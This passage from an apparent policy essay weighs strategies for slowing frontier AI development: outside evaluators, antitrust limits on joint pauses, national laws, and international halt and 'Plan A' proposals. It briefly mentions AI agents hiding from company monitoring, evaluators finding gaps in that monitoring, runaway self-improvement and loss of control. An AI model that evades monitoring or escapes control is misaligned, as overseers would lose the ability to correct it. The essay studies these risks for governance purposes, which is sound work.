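
Other employees may become more cautious in either case, because they do not know exactly what the three did wrong. Wang wrote that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. This matters as much to evaluators as formal access does, since employees who are afraid to talk will not tell them where to look. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four organisations OpenAI signed up in November.

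Companies have made much less progress on the rest of Amodei's plan, which depends on governments and, for joint slowdowns, on antitrust law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Employees who had asked in September for a pause had instead got evaluators and a draft of what a law might contain.

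### What caused the change?

The attack on Hugging Face is the most obvious cause. Amodei named it, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That same month Altman, who had previously been a leading advocate of speed, said companies might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

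The attack cannot fully explain Anthropic's shift, which began before it. In June the company publicly backed a way to slow or briefly halt potentially dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. That month Amodei also called for mandatory outside testing and an agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In July he was still talking about having the option to slow down, but by September he thought companies had to do it. The attack probably influenced that last change more than his general position.

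Employees plainly affected the timing. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay that Saturday. But Amodei may have started the essay before Coxon wrote anything, since it ran to 3,800 words and included a detailed plan. At Anthropic, at least, staff were not pushing a reluctant management, because the chief executive and several co-founders had signed the staff letter. Signatures alone were not enough at Meta, though it differs from Anthropic and OpenAI in many other ways.

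Outside groups had been campaigning for months. In March the Future of Life Institute helped organise a declaration on AI by unions, religious groups, progressives and conservatives such as Steve Bannon, and it spent $8 million on advertising in five states. No frontier company made a comparable promise that spring. Still, the campaigns may have made the summer's news more damaging by preparing more voters and politicians to see a hacking incident as a sign of something worse. The evidence is stronger that evaluators shaped what the companies promised. METR had said in June that it needed deeper access to judge OpenAI's monitoring, and Amodei linked to METR's investigation when he described the attack.

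The companies also had financial interests. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, and that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft with US regulators. The share offerings are weak evidence about motive because they would fit either caution or a refusal to slow down. A cynic can say that a reputation for caution reassures investors who fear lawsuits and regulation, but could also have explained a refusal by saying that investors want growth.

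Self-interest better explains the form of the promises. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company near the front has little to lose from a slowdown that preserves companies' relative positions, but a lot to lose from slowing down alone. Anthropic promised unconditionally to admit evaluators, which carries less commercial risk, but left slowing down to be agreed with rivals.

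The most plausible account is that the attack made the danger concrete, employees made it awkward for the companies to stay silent, and competition kept the companies from promising more. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because they followed one another within about nine weeks and each strengthened the others. Coxon said the attack had added to his fears before he resigned. We do not know what Amodei would have written after the attack if Coxon had not resigned, or whether Coxon's post would have attracted much notice without the attack. Dated drafts of the essay or internal messages from that week would help, and California's lawsuit may reveal some of OpenAI's messages.

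### Should one organisation do both?

A company may behave unsafely because it misunderstands a danger or because avoiding the danger would hurt its business too much. Insiders are better placed to correct the misunderstanding, and outsiders are better placed to change the business incentives. If an employee shows her managers that agents can hide from the company's monitoring, the managers will understand the danger better, but they may still release the model if a rival is about to launch. A campaigner can make that release more damaging to the company without knowing how to build a better monitor.

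This division of labour reflects what each group tends to do best, but there are exceptions. Amodei thinks a company can change its rivals' incentives from inside the industry, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. This is his own account, but it is consistent with other evidence that companies fear losing talented staff.

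Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises two objections. The first is that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about its practices. The second, more serious objection is that by staying at the front, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best company's safety work is inadequate. Someone who believes it is inadequate has reason to prefer incentives from outside the industry.

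Organisations have a stronger reason than individuals to specialise in either cooperation or pressure. A company shows its systems to an evaluator because it expects a fair report, even an embarrassing one. It has less reason to trust a group that is also running a boycott, and readers may suspect such a group of choosing findings that suit its campaign. Campaigners also need distance from companies. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* reports that the Future of Life Institute deliberately left out industry representatives when it brought together about 90 people to work on its declaration. The institute's staff said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions, so an organisation with researchers inside Anthropic would have fitted in poorly.

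Commercial ties to a company, such as selling it consultancy, can damage an evaluator's neutrality as much as organising protests against it can. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Yet one of them, the consultancy Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

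Separate organisations still have to avoid undermining one another. In 2025 Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged AI safety advocates to accept a deal in Congress quickly, even if that meant abandoning allies who cared more about children or jobs. The deal would have regulated frontier AI and overridden many state laws. Leicht expected concerns about children and jobs to draw attention away from frontier safety and weaken its advocates. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer replied that such a deal would make safety advocates look too close to the industry, and that nobody would trust them in the next fight. Events in the summer of 2026 have so far favoured waiting, since frontier safety has attracted more political attention. Hashim's point about trust would apply even if Leicht's forecast had been right.

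This separation still leaves room for evaluators to argue in public. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Seven weeks later, OpenAI let Apollo in, though with less access than employees have. A reasonable rule is that evaluators can publish damaging findings and complain about what they could not examine, but should leave boycotts and demands about particular releases to others.

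Following that rule can be hard on the people who help them. METR declined to comment on the firings at OpenAI, although it had dealt directly with Korbak and may have known better than any other outsider whether his conduct was unusual. It could have endangered its access by taking his side, or frightened off other employees by taking OpenAI's. A campaign group has no such access to protect, so it can demand an explanation from OpenAI. A regulator with the power to see the records could check whether that explanation is true.

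## What can be done if the companies will not change?

Someone who thinks a company will race ahead whatever its staff advise or its critics threaten should expect little from engagement or outside pressure. This is why the earlier payoff model favoured government when confidence in a company was low. Pessimism about alignment has the same effect, because if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a company could meet every demand for better testing and still build one it cannot control.

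The remaining options are to change things a company doesn't decide: the law, the supply of chips, the strength of its rivals, the state of the science, and how well society can withstand an attack. The company can still resist most of these efforts, usually by lobbying.

### How far does national law reach?

A law can change how an indifferent company behaves, as governments showed when they made xAI restrict Grok. For a law to work, officials must be able to detect a breach, the penalty must be larger than the gain from breaking the rule, and the wording must cover the dangerous conduct.

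California's SB 53 has weak penalties. A violation carries a fine of at most $1 million, which a developer just large enough to face the law's main duties earns in less than a day. Illinois has followed with its own law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

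The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. These powers are the closest existing law comes to a way of slowing or stopping AI development. But the legal duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover a model that it uses only to build its successor.

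These laws mainly make companies describe their conduct and do much less to limit it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*, suggests a more direct limit in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A government could require companies to use, say, 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. An inspector could in principle check this from records of how the company used its chips, without judging whether any model was aligned.

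### Could the companies agree to slow down together?

Some executives say they would slow down if their rivals did. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines whether American antitrust law would let them. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn it without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

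Felstead applied this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated and put safeguards in place. The legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause:

- **Each company decides alone, under public pressure.** The risk is small, because there is no agreement.
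- **The companies sign a contract to pause together.** There is a considerable risk that a court would find the contract illegal *per se*.
- **Each company signs separately with the same auditor.** One company's failed test would still limit another's output, but an independent auditor with objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- **A law orders the pause.** Companies that obey it do not break antitrust law.

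Congress could remove much of the risk by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, but that guarantee does not cover limits on output. Felstead would make an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, could also issue new guidance. Guidance is faster than legislation but weaker, since private parties could still sue and a new administration could reverse it.

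Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a joint pause, but it gives companies little reason to refuse other kinds of cooperation. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports probably raise no serious antitrust problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. A company that says antitrust law prevents it from pausing could ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement in advance.

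Even a lawful agreement between companies needs willing parties, and a company that refuses to join can overtake those that do. Such agreements can therefore address competitive pressure, but they can't restrain a company that doesn't care about safety.

### Barnett and Scher's case for a halt

A national law could bind every company in one country, but companies elsewhere could continue. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways governments might deal with this. They write for their team at MIRI, the technical governance team, not for MIRI as a whole. The ratings below are theirs. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

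| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The United States races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Leave development to the companies, with little interference | High | High | Mid | Mid |
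| Threat of Sabotage | Rival powers hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher reject Light-Touch partly because they expect foreign spies to steal the companies' models and governments to step in once AI matters enough to national security. A US National Project would have to keep its lead, avoid provoking a war and align a superintelligence quickly. Threats of sabotage keep the peace only while each side can see the other's projects and disable them in time, which may become harder if AI needs fewer chips.

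Their preferred course has two parts, the Off Switch and the Halt. The Off Switch is the set of laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments shut down dangerous projects. The Halt is the decision to use it, perhaps for decades. Governments would first deal with any emergency, then agree on a pause of months or years, and use that time to arrange a longer moratorium. They would rely mainly on controlling advanced chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, such large numbers are easy to detect, and only a few firms make them.

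Barnett and Scher expect alignment to be so hard that a superintelligence built soon would probably cause extinction, whichever country built it. A reader who thinks alignment is easier should lower their estimate of the risk of losing control in the other three scenarios, though the risks of war and dictatorship would remain. Their argument also assumes that countries can reach a lasting consensus and that monitoring would work. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that better algorithms may allow dangerous training on fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch more and more of the world's computers.

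Critics worry that a body able to halt AI everywhere could abuse that power. Barnett and Scher reply that a treaty with the same rules for everyone is safer than control by whichever country wins the race. That comparison is fair for a US National Project but less convincing for Light-Touch, which they also rate as a medium risk for lock-in.

They accept that there is not yet enough political will for a halt, so for now they ask governments only to build the switch. This is a modest request, since someone can want the switch without expecting to use it. But building it could take years, and an emergency may come first. They list as an open question whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow.

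### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

*AI 2040*'s Plan A, which differs from Greenblatt's, would slow AI down without stopping it for good. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The later plans differ too. Greenblatt's Plan D relies on a small team at an unwilling company, while the AI Futures Project's Plan D is a race to superintelligence.

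Kokotajlo describes four principles in his interview with 80,000 Hours:

- **Buy time.** The United States and China ban the rapid spiral in which AI systems improve their successors.
- **Open the research.** Companies publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread the technology.** Companies in several countries can catch up, so that nobody gets an overwhelming lead.
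- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the two countries destroy the data centres built since it began.

The deal has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Under the plan in *Introducing Plan A*, the governments would jointly control the few firms that design and make AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

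Both countries would stop all training while they negotiated, then resume under a limit on capabilities that they would raise together. They would pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. People would keep these systems under heavy guard and use them to work out how to align more powerful ones.

*AI 2040 Plan A* also considers a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S and which resembles Barnett and Scher's halt. Its main objection is that treaties end. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. During a long shutdown, a government might also hide 1.5 percent of its chips and, after more than a decade, use them to build a superintelligence in secret. Even so, according to passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, people should prefer Plan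 S if they expect the deal to last and do not think that more capable AI systems would help much with safety.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that they would help. In comments collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, he predicts that people working on alignment with AI systems would probably settle on wrong answers and go ahead anyway. He still called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, and thought that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuaded leaders to shut AI development down. He disagrees with the scenario more about how to use the extra time than about whether to seek it.

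### What could go wrong with Plan A?

The most detailed objection comes from Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software but lets countries keep building data centres. By the plan's own figures, the world's computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement an estimated five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, self-improvement would be 25 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, self-improvement would be about 600 times faster, and the same process might take less than a day.

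The paper proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first and face retaliation. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return and might still be behind. Factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, and by then they could make up most of the economy.

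Davidson would rather ban new data centres at first and let software improve slowly, because governments could allow more chips later but would find it very hard to give them up. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, who had worked on the scenario, favours a similar approach and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years. Larsen accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and destruction are reliable. That is a lot to rely on, so Davidson's version seems the better place to start, though he is unsure which is safer overall. He says its main drawback is that adding chips is probably safer than improving software as a way to make AI more capable, because developers can use very large models that reason in words people can read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

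Other critics think the United States and China would never reach a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. A critical essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario adds that the scenario has no real procedure for settling disputes. Inspectors could reveal a dangerous training method, but whether the countries then banned it would depend on their bargaining power.

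A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China could benefit from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. The AI Futures Project put the chance that such a project would succeed below 10 percent, which does not fully answer the reader. But the agreement would also limit China's declared projects. China might never sign unless its government believed in the danger from AI, and a government that believed in it would have little reason to cheat in small ways.

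Séb Krier made a different complaint, that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the opposite. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, thinks that even a partial version of the plan would help, because verification and openness achieve much of the benefit and a poor agreement could lead to a better one.

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe. It can still be worth pursuing, because he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. On his view, each extra percentage point of probability for Plan A would lower the overall risk by at least 0.35 points. For someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon, the same campaign would impose large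 burdens for little gain.

### Should we trust governments more than companies?

People who distrust companies should test governments in the same way, by their competence, their incentives and whether they keep their promises.

**Competence.** In three weeks, two visiting researchers found serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, so a small expert team can achieve a lot if it has access. Most governments have few such experts, and frontier companies can pay them far more. Monitoring chips takes less expertise than judging whether a model is aligned, which is a good reason for governments to start there.

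Governments want economic growth and military advantage, and companies encourage them to see AI as a contest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling the president that America must win the AI war. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips. *AI 2040* predicts that the leading AI companies will strongly oppose Plan A. Working through government therefore reduces dependence on the companies' goodwill but does not end it.

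China's motives are harder to judge. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, China would give up less by agreeing to limits on the most powerful systems. But its leaders may also see less need for a deal, and American politicians who accept Chan's account have less reason to think they are in a race.

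Governments do not always keep their promises. Barnett and Scher cite two encouraging treaties, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Biological Weapons Convention. The second is a mixed precedent because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The convention had no system of inspections, so the case supports Plan A's insistence on verification. Governments also retreat from domestic rules, as the European Union did in July 2026 when it postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even so, laws have an advantage over companies' pledges because a company cannot repeal a law by itself.

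In the summer of 2026, governments got the kind of warning that advocates of a halt had been waiting for. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it deserves about as much trust as the companies' own safety frameworks. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

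A few days earlier, the United States and China had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a new dialogue, with a further exchange due by November. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A regular meeting is useful, but Plan A would require each country to let the other's auditors into its data centres. These responses are a real change for an administration that had opposed "AI safety". They also suggest that a halt or a verified slowdown would take a much greater shock, or several more years of persuasion.

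Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so regulating American companies would slow them too. Barnett and Scher similarly suggest that a domestic halt could show other countries that America was serious. The halt would be safe only while the American lead lasted, and if that lead was small, they would want China to pause at the same time.

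### Routes that need less from governments

Outsiders can support a more careful company against a careless one, for example with money, talent or government contracts. Suppose a careless company would cause a catastrophe with probability 20 percent if it built superintelligence first, and a careful one with probability 10 percent. If outside support raised the careful company's chance of being first from 40 to 50 percent, the overall risk would fall from 16 to 15 percent. But if the support also sped up the race and added 2 points to each company's risk, the overall risk would rise to 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a small acceleration could cancel the benefit. Someone who thinks that every company's methods would fail has no reason to favour any of them.

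The safest way to help a careful company would be for its rivals to stop racing against it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead observes that the charter doesn't define "safety-conscious" or "close", and that an agreement to carry out the promise might break antitrust law.

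Independent researchers can start work on alignment without any company's permission. One commenter on Plan A argued that the kind of work done at MIRI hardly needs computing power, so limits on chips would slow the companies much more than these researchers. However, Barnett and Scher think alignment may take decades, and Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve it in ten years without help from AI. Independent researchers therefore depend on others to give them enough time, and on the eventual developers to use what they find.

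Making society harder to harm faces the fewest political obstacles. Barnett and Scher suggest screening for dangerous pathogens, checking the identity of customers who use sensitive services, and adding fail-safes to power grids and stock markets. They doubt that such defences would be enough, because biological weapons are probably easier to make than to defend against. *AI 2040* also recommends defences against biological attack but strongly favours preventing one. These measures would do more against terrorists, or an early AI system that had escaped, than against a superintelligence. They might still help society survive an accident that finally persuades governments to act.

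### Plans that can survive a wrong assumption

None of these routes is reliable, which is a reason to plan for several futures. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* distinguishes plans that depend on every step succeeding from plans whose later steps still work when earlier ones fail. Its example of the first kind is the plan in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper. The essay counts eight conditions that the plan needs, including that capabilities improve without sudden jumps, that tests reveal dangerous abilities, and that Google will spend enough computing power on alignment even when it has more profitable uses for it. If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 percent. The essay credits the paper for its second line of defence, which is meant to work even if the model is misaligned.

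If three independent routes each have a 40 percent chance of success, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The essay calls Barnett and Scher's report the broadest plan anyone has published, because it covers how each of its four scenarios could end well. According to the essay, they favour a halt because it depends on the fewest conditions. But the number of conditions matters less than the probability that all of them hold, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote. A single condition with a 30 percent chance is less likely to hold than eight independent conditions with a 90 percent chance each, and the chance of a lasting international consensus may well be that low.

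Routes can also fail together, because strong national laws, a halt and Plan A all need politicians who are willing to restrain AI companies. If there is a 50 percent chance of having such politicians, pursuing more of these plans cannot raise the overall chance of success above 50 percent. A broad strategy should therefore include some work that would help without them, such as defences against biological attack or monitoring by worried staff at a careless company. Some routes interfere with each other. Money for a careful rival can speed up the race that a treaty is supposed to slow, and publishing all research, as Plan A requires, could spread the algorithms that would undermine a halt.

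Verification would be useful in more of these futures than almost any other measure. Inspectors would need it for a halt or Plan A, and companies that have promised to pause if their rivals do would need it to know whether those rivals had stopped. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers could start building and testing the equipment now, before any government has agreed to use it.

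## Can pessimism about the companies distort strategic advice?

Much of the case for working through governments rests on a low opinion of the companies. If that opinion is too low, advisers will steer people who would have done more good at Anthropic into treaty campaigns. They will make the opposite mistake if it is too high.

A low estimate is biased only if the evidence doesn't support it. Someone may think xAI is careless because they have read its safety framework. A better test for bias is whether a person would treat similar evidence the same way if it pointed in the other direction. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a company paused voluntarily and later dropped a safety pledge, which left the probability that it was committed at 0.60. A pessimist who counted the dropped pledge but dismissed the pause would arrive at 0.33, and an optimist who did the reverse would arrive at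 0.75. Both would be wrong to leave out evidence, even though they could defend everything they had counted.

### When does a wrong estimate matter?

The payoff model gives a rough idea of the damage. Advisers choose which option to recommend using their own estimate of p, the probability that the company is committed, but the option's worth depends on the estimate that the evidence supports.

| p the evidence supports | p the adviser gives | Best option | Option advised | Loss |
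|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Engagement | Government | 5.2 − 3.4 = 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Government | Engagement | 3.7 − 1.6 = 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Engagement | Engagement | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Engagement | Pressure | 5.2 − 5.0 = 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Engagement | Government | 8.8 − 3.1 = 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Government | Engagement | 3.9 − (−0.8) = 4.7 |

An error of 0.3 loses 1.8, 2.1 or nothing, depending on where it falls, so a badly biased adviser can still give good advice. A small error that crosses a threshold also does little harm, because the two options are worth nearly the same there. With these numbers, excessive trust and excessive suspicion do about equal damage, so erring towards suspicion is no safer.

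An adviser who is right about p can also give bad advice because of another mistaken belief. In the earlier example, two people both put p at 0.50 but disagreed about whether insiders could do good at an uncommitted company. If insiders can, the person who doubted it and chose pressure loses 2.0, the same loss as from a large error about the company's sincerity.

These are losses for one person. If 500 people follow the same adviser, they all make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out.

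### How pessimism can mislead

People easily mistake a technical disagreement for bad faith. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain this by naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. People with that conviction expect other reasonable people to agree once they have the same information. When others still disagree, the natural explanation is that something, such as self-interest or peer pressure, is distorting their judgement. People may also look for bias in their own thinking, but they rarely find any, because a bias usually feels like a good reason. They give this introspection much more weight than an opponent's report of having looked and found nothing.

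In the dispute over Google DeepMind's plan, a critic could easily have taken Rohin Shah's doubts about needing a plan for superintelligence as evasion, when the two of them mainly had different standards for what a plan should contain.

Pessimists may also hear mostly from people who left. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is reckless. If 10 percent of the worried employees speak in public and only 1 percent of the others do, outsiders hear from ten critics and nine defenders. They could conclude that the staff are evenly split, although nine in ten are fairly content. Contracts that forbid criticism have the opposite effect. If they silenced nine of the ten critics, outsiders would hear from one critic and nine defenders, which matches the split among the staff. An outsider who knows that both effects exist still doesn't know which is larger at a particular company.

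Another mistake is to use the same p for every company. Suppose one company deserves a p of 0.8 and another 0.2. An adviser who uses the average of 0.5 for both will recommend pressure in each case. That loses 1.6 at the better company, where engagement was the right choice, and 0.8 at the worse one, where government was the right choice.

Some people give the same advice about every company without making this mistake. In a comment on the essay that tells software engineers never to join a frontier company, a reader suggested that OpenAI was a lost cause for alignment researchers but that Anthropic was at least trying. The reply accepted that Anthropic was trying, but said it was failing, was not on track to notice, and could not afford to stop for long if its researchers advised it to. Someone who believes this sees the difference between the companies but thinks it is too small to matter.

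People can keep an opinion after the evidence stops supporting it. Someone who decided in early 2025 that no frontier company would ever hold back a finished model should have reconsidered when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But new evidence does not always favour the companies. In the same year, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and OpenAI fired three safety researchers, so someone who was optimistic in early 2025 had at least as much to reconsider.

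Pessimistic advice can also make itself true. Suppose a company would be committed with probability 0.6 if careful researchers kept joining, and 0.4 if they stopped. An adviser who says 0.4 and persuades them to stay away will then be right. According to the reply about Anthropic, their absence would not matter much, because even a company with no alignment researchers could apply good methods that outsiders had published. The experience of people who work at the companies suggests otherwise. Shah and an Anthropic employee both described how hard it is, even for insiders, to get any safety measure into a working system.

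### Are the companies only pretending?

A commenter on the essay accused it of "selectively applied fatalism". He argued that if frontier companies had even a 20 percent chance of building an aligned superintelligence, a good researcher might raise it a little, and that raising it to 20.01 percent would be an incredible achievement for one person.

In reply, an opponent assumed that non-profit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80 percent chance of solving the problem. A new employee who raised a company's chance by 0.01 points might also speed the company up, leaving the non-profits less time. The opponent calculated that the employee would do net harm if this lowered the non-profits' chance by 0.0025 points or more.

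The harm and the benefit are equal at exactly 0.0025 points, if the two efforts are independent and success by either is enough. The employee's improvement matters only in the 20 percent of cases where the non-profits fail, so it is worth 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points. Damage to the non-profits matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the company fails, so a loss of 0.0025 points cancels the gain (0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002), and any larger loss outweighs it. This result depends heavily on the non-profits' 80 percent chance of success. If their chance were also 20 percent, the employee would have to harm them as much as he helped the company to cancel the benefit.

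The reader replied that such probabilities were possible but unrealistic. He also complained that people present the argument as common sense for anyone who accepts that AI could be catastrophic, when it assumes that companies will fail at alignment and that non-profits can succeed. Most people who worry about AI don't accept that assumption, so he thought it should be in the headline.

His opponent then defended the assumption by saying that the companies were "only pretending to try to solve alignment". On this view, their leaders did not treat alignment as a serious goal, would not give researchers enough computing power or cooperation, and would obstruct work whose conclusions threatened profits. A non-profit might be short of money but would spend what it had in good faith.

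The reader called this too cynical. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so an employee who raised the subject had plenty of precedent. He suggested that the real disagreement was technical. He expected successful alignment work to look much like ordinary deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, and thought that purely theoretical approaches would fail. Somebody who expected the opposite would conclude from the companies' work that they weren't trying.

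The opponent agreed with this diagnosis, but added that he distrusted Sam Altman too much to treat Altman's signature as evidence. He also thought people had a motive to believe in ordinary deep learning, because that belief let them take enjoyable, well-paid, prestigious jobs without feeling guilty. Unless he knew something about a believer's integrity, he would assume the person probably held the belief because it was convenient.

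"This is what I mean about selective cynicism!" the reader answered. He had heard the same argument against theorists, that they preferred a pleasant non-profit job to the fierce competition of mainstream deep learning. He found it unconvincing in both cases.

He was right about the inconsistency. Selective cynicism means explaining opponents' beliefs by self-interest without considering whether self-interest also explains the beliefs of one's own side. But fairness does not require discounting both sides equally. Frontier companies usually pay far more than non-profits, so it is reasonable to discount their employees' opinions more heavily than the theorists', as long as one discounts the theorists' opinions somewhat too.

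The opponent also drew too much from company researchers' motives, which can justify ignoring what they say but aren't evidence that it is false. Suppose a researcher has a 0.9 probability of saying that ordinary deep learning can solve alignment if the claim is true, and a 0.7 probability of saying so if it is false, because the belief suits them. Hearing the researcher say it should raise a listener's probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.56. If convenience alone determined what researchers said, that probability would stay at 0.50. A cynic needs a technical argument to lower it, and the opponent admitted that he knew more about how corporations behave than about alignment.

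Later events count against the strong claim that companies depend on denying the danger. Altman and Dario Amodei have since publicly described the danger in alarming terms, and both their companies have held back some work. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a company will sideline safety work or deny it resources when it gets in the way. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it had been promised.

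Other readers argued about whether the companies had aligned anything. One said that their models already behaved better than anyone would have imagined ten years earlier. Another answered that this behaviour would not help at all against a superintelligence, and that current models still flattered users and could be jailbroken. The two meant different things by "aligned" but did not dispute how the models behave, and each could have mistaken the other for a propagandist.

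### Should Conjecture have tested its pessimism?

Conjecture, a London alignment start-up, was confrontational toward both the leading AI companies and the people who cooperated with them. An affiliated group ran advertisements against AI safety efforts it considered too timid. Critics accepted that Conjecture needed some hostility to make its disagreement clear, but they worried that hostility would train its staff to defend their positions instead of examining them, and would eventually lead the mainstream to ignore the company.

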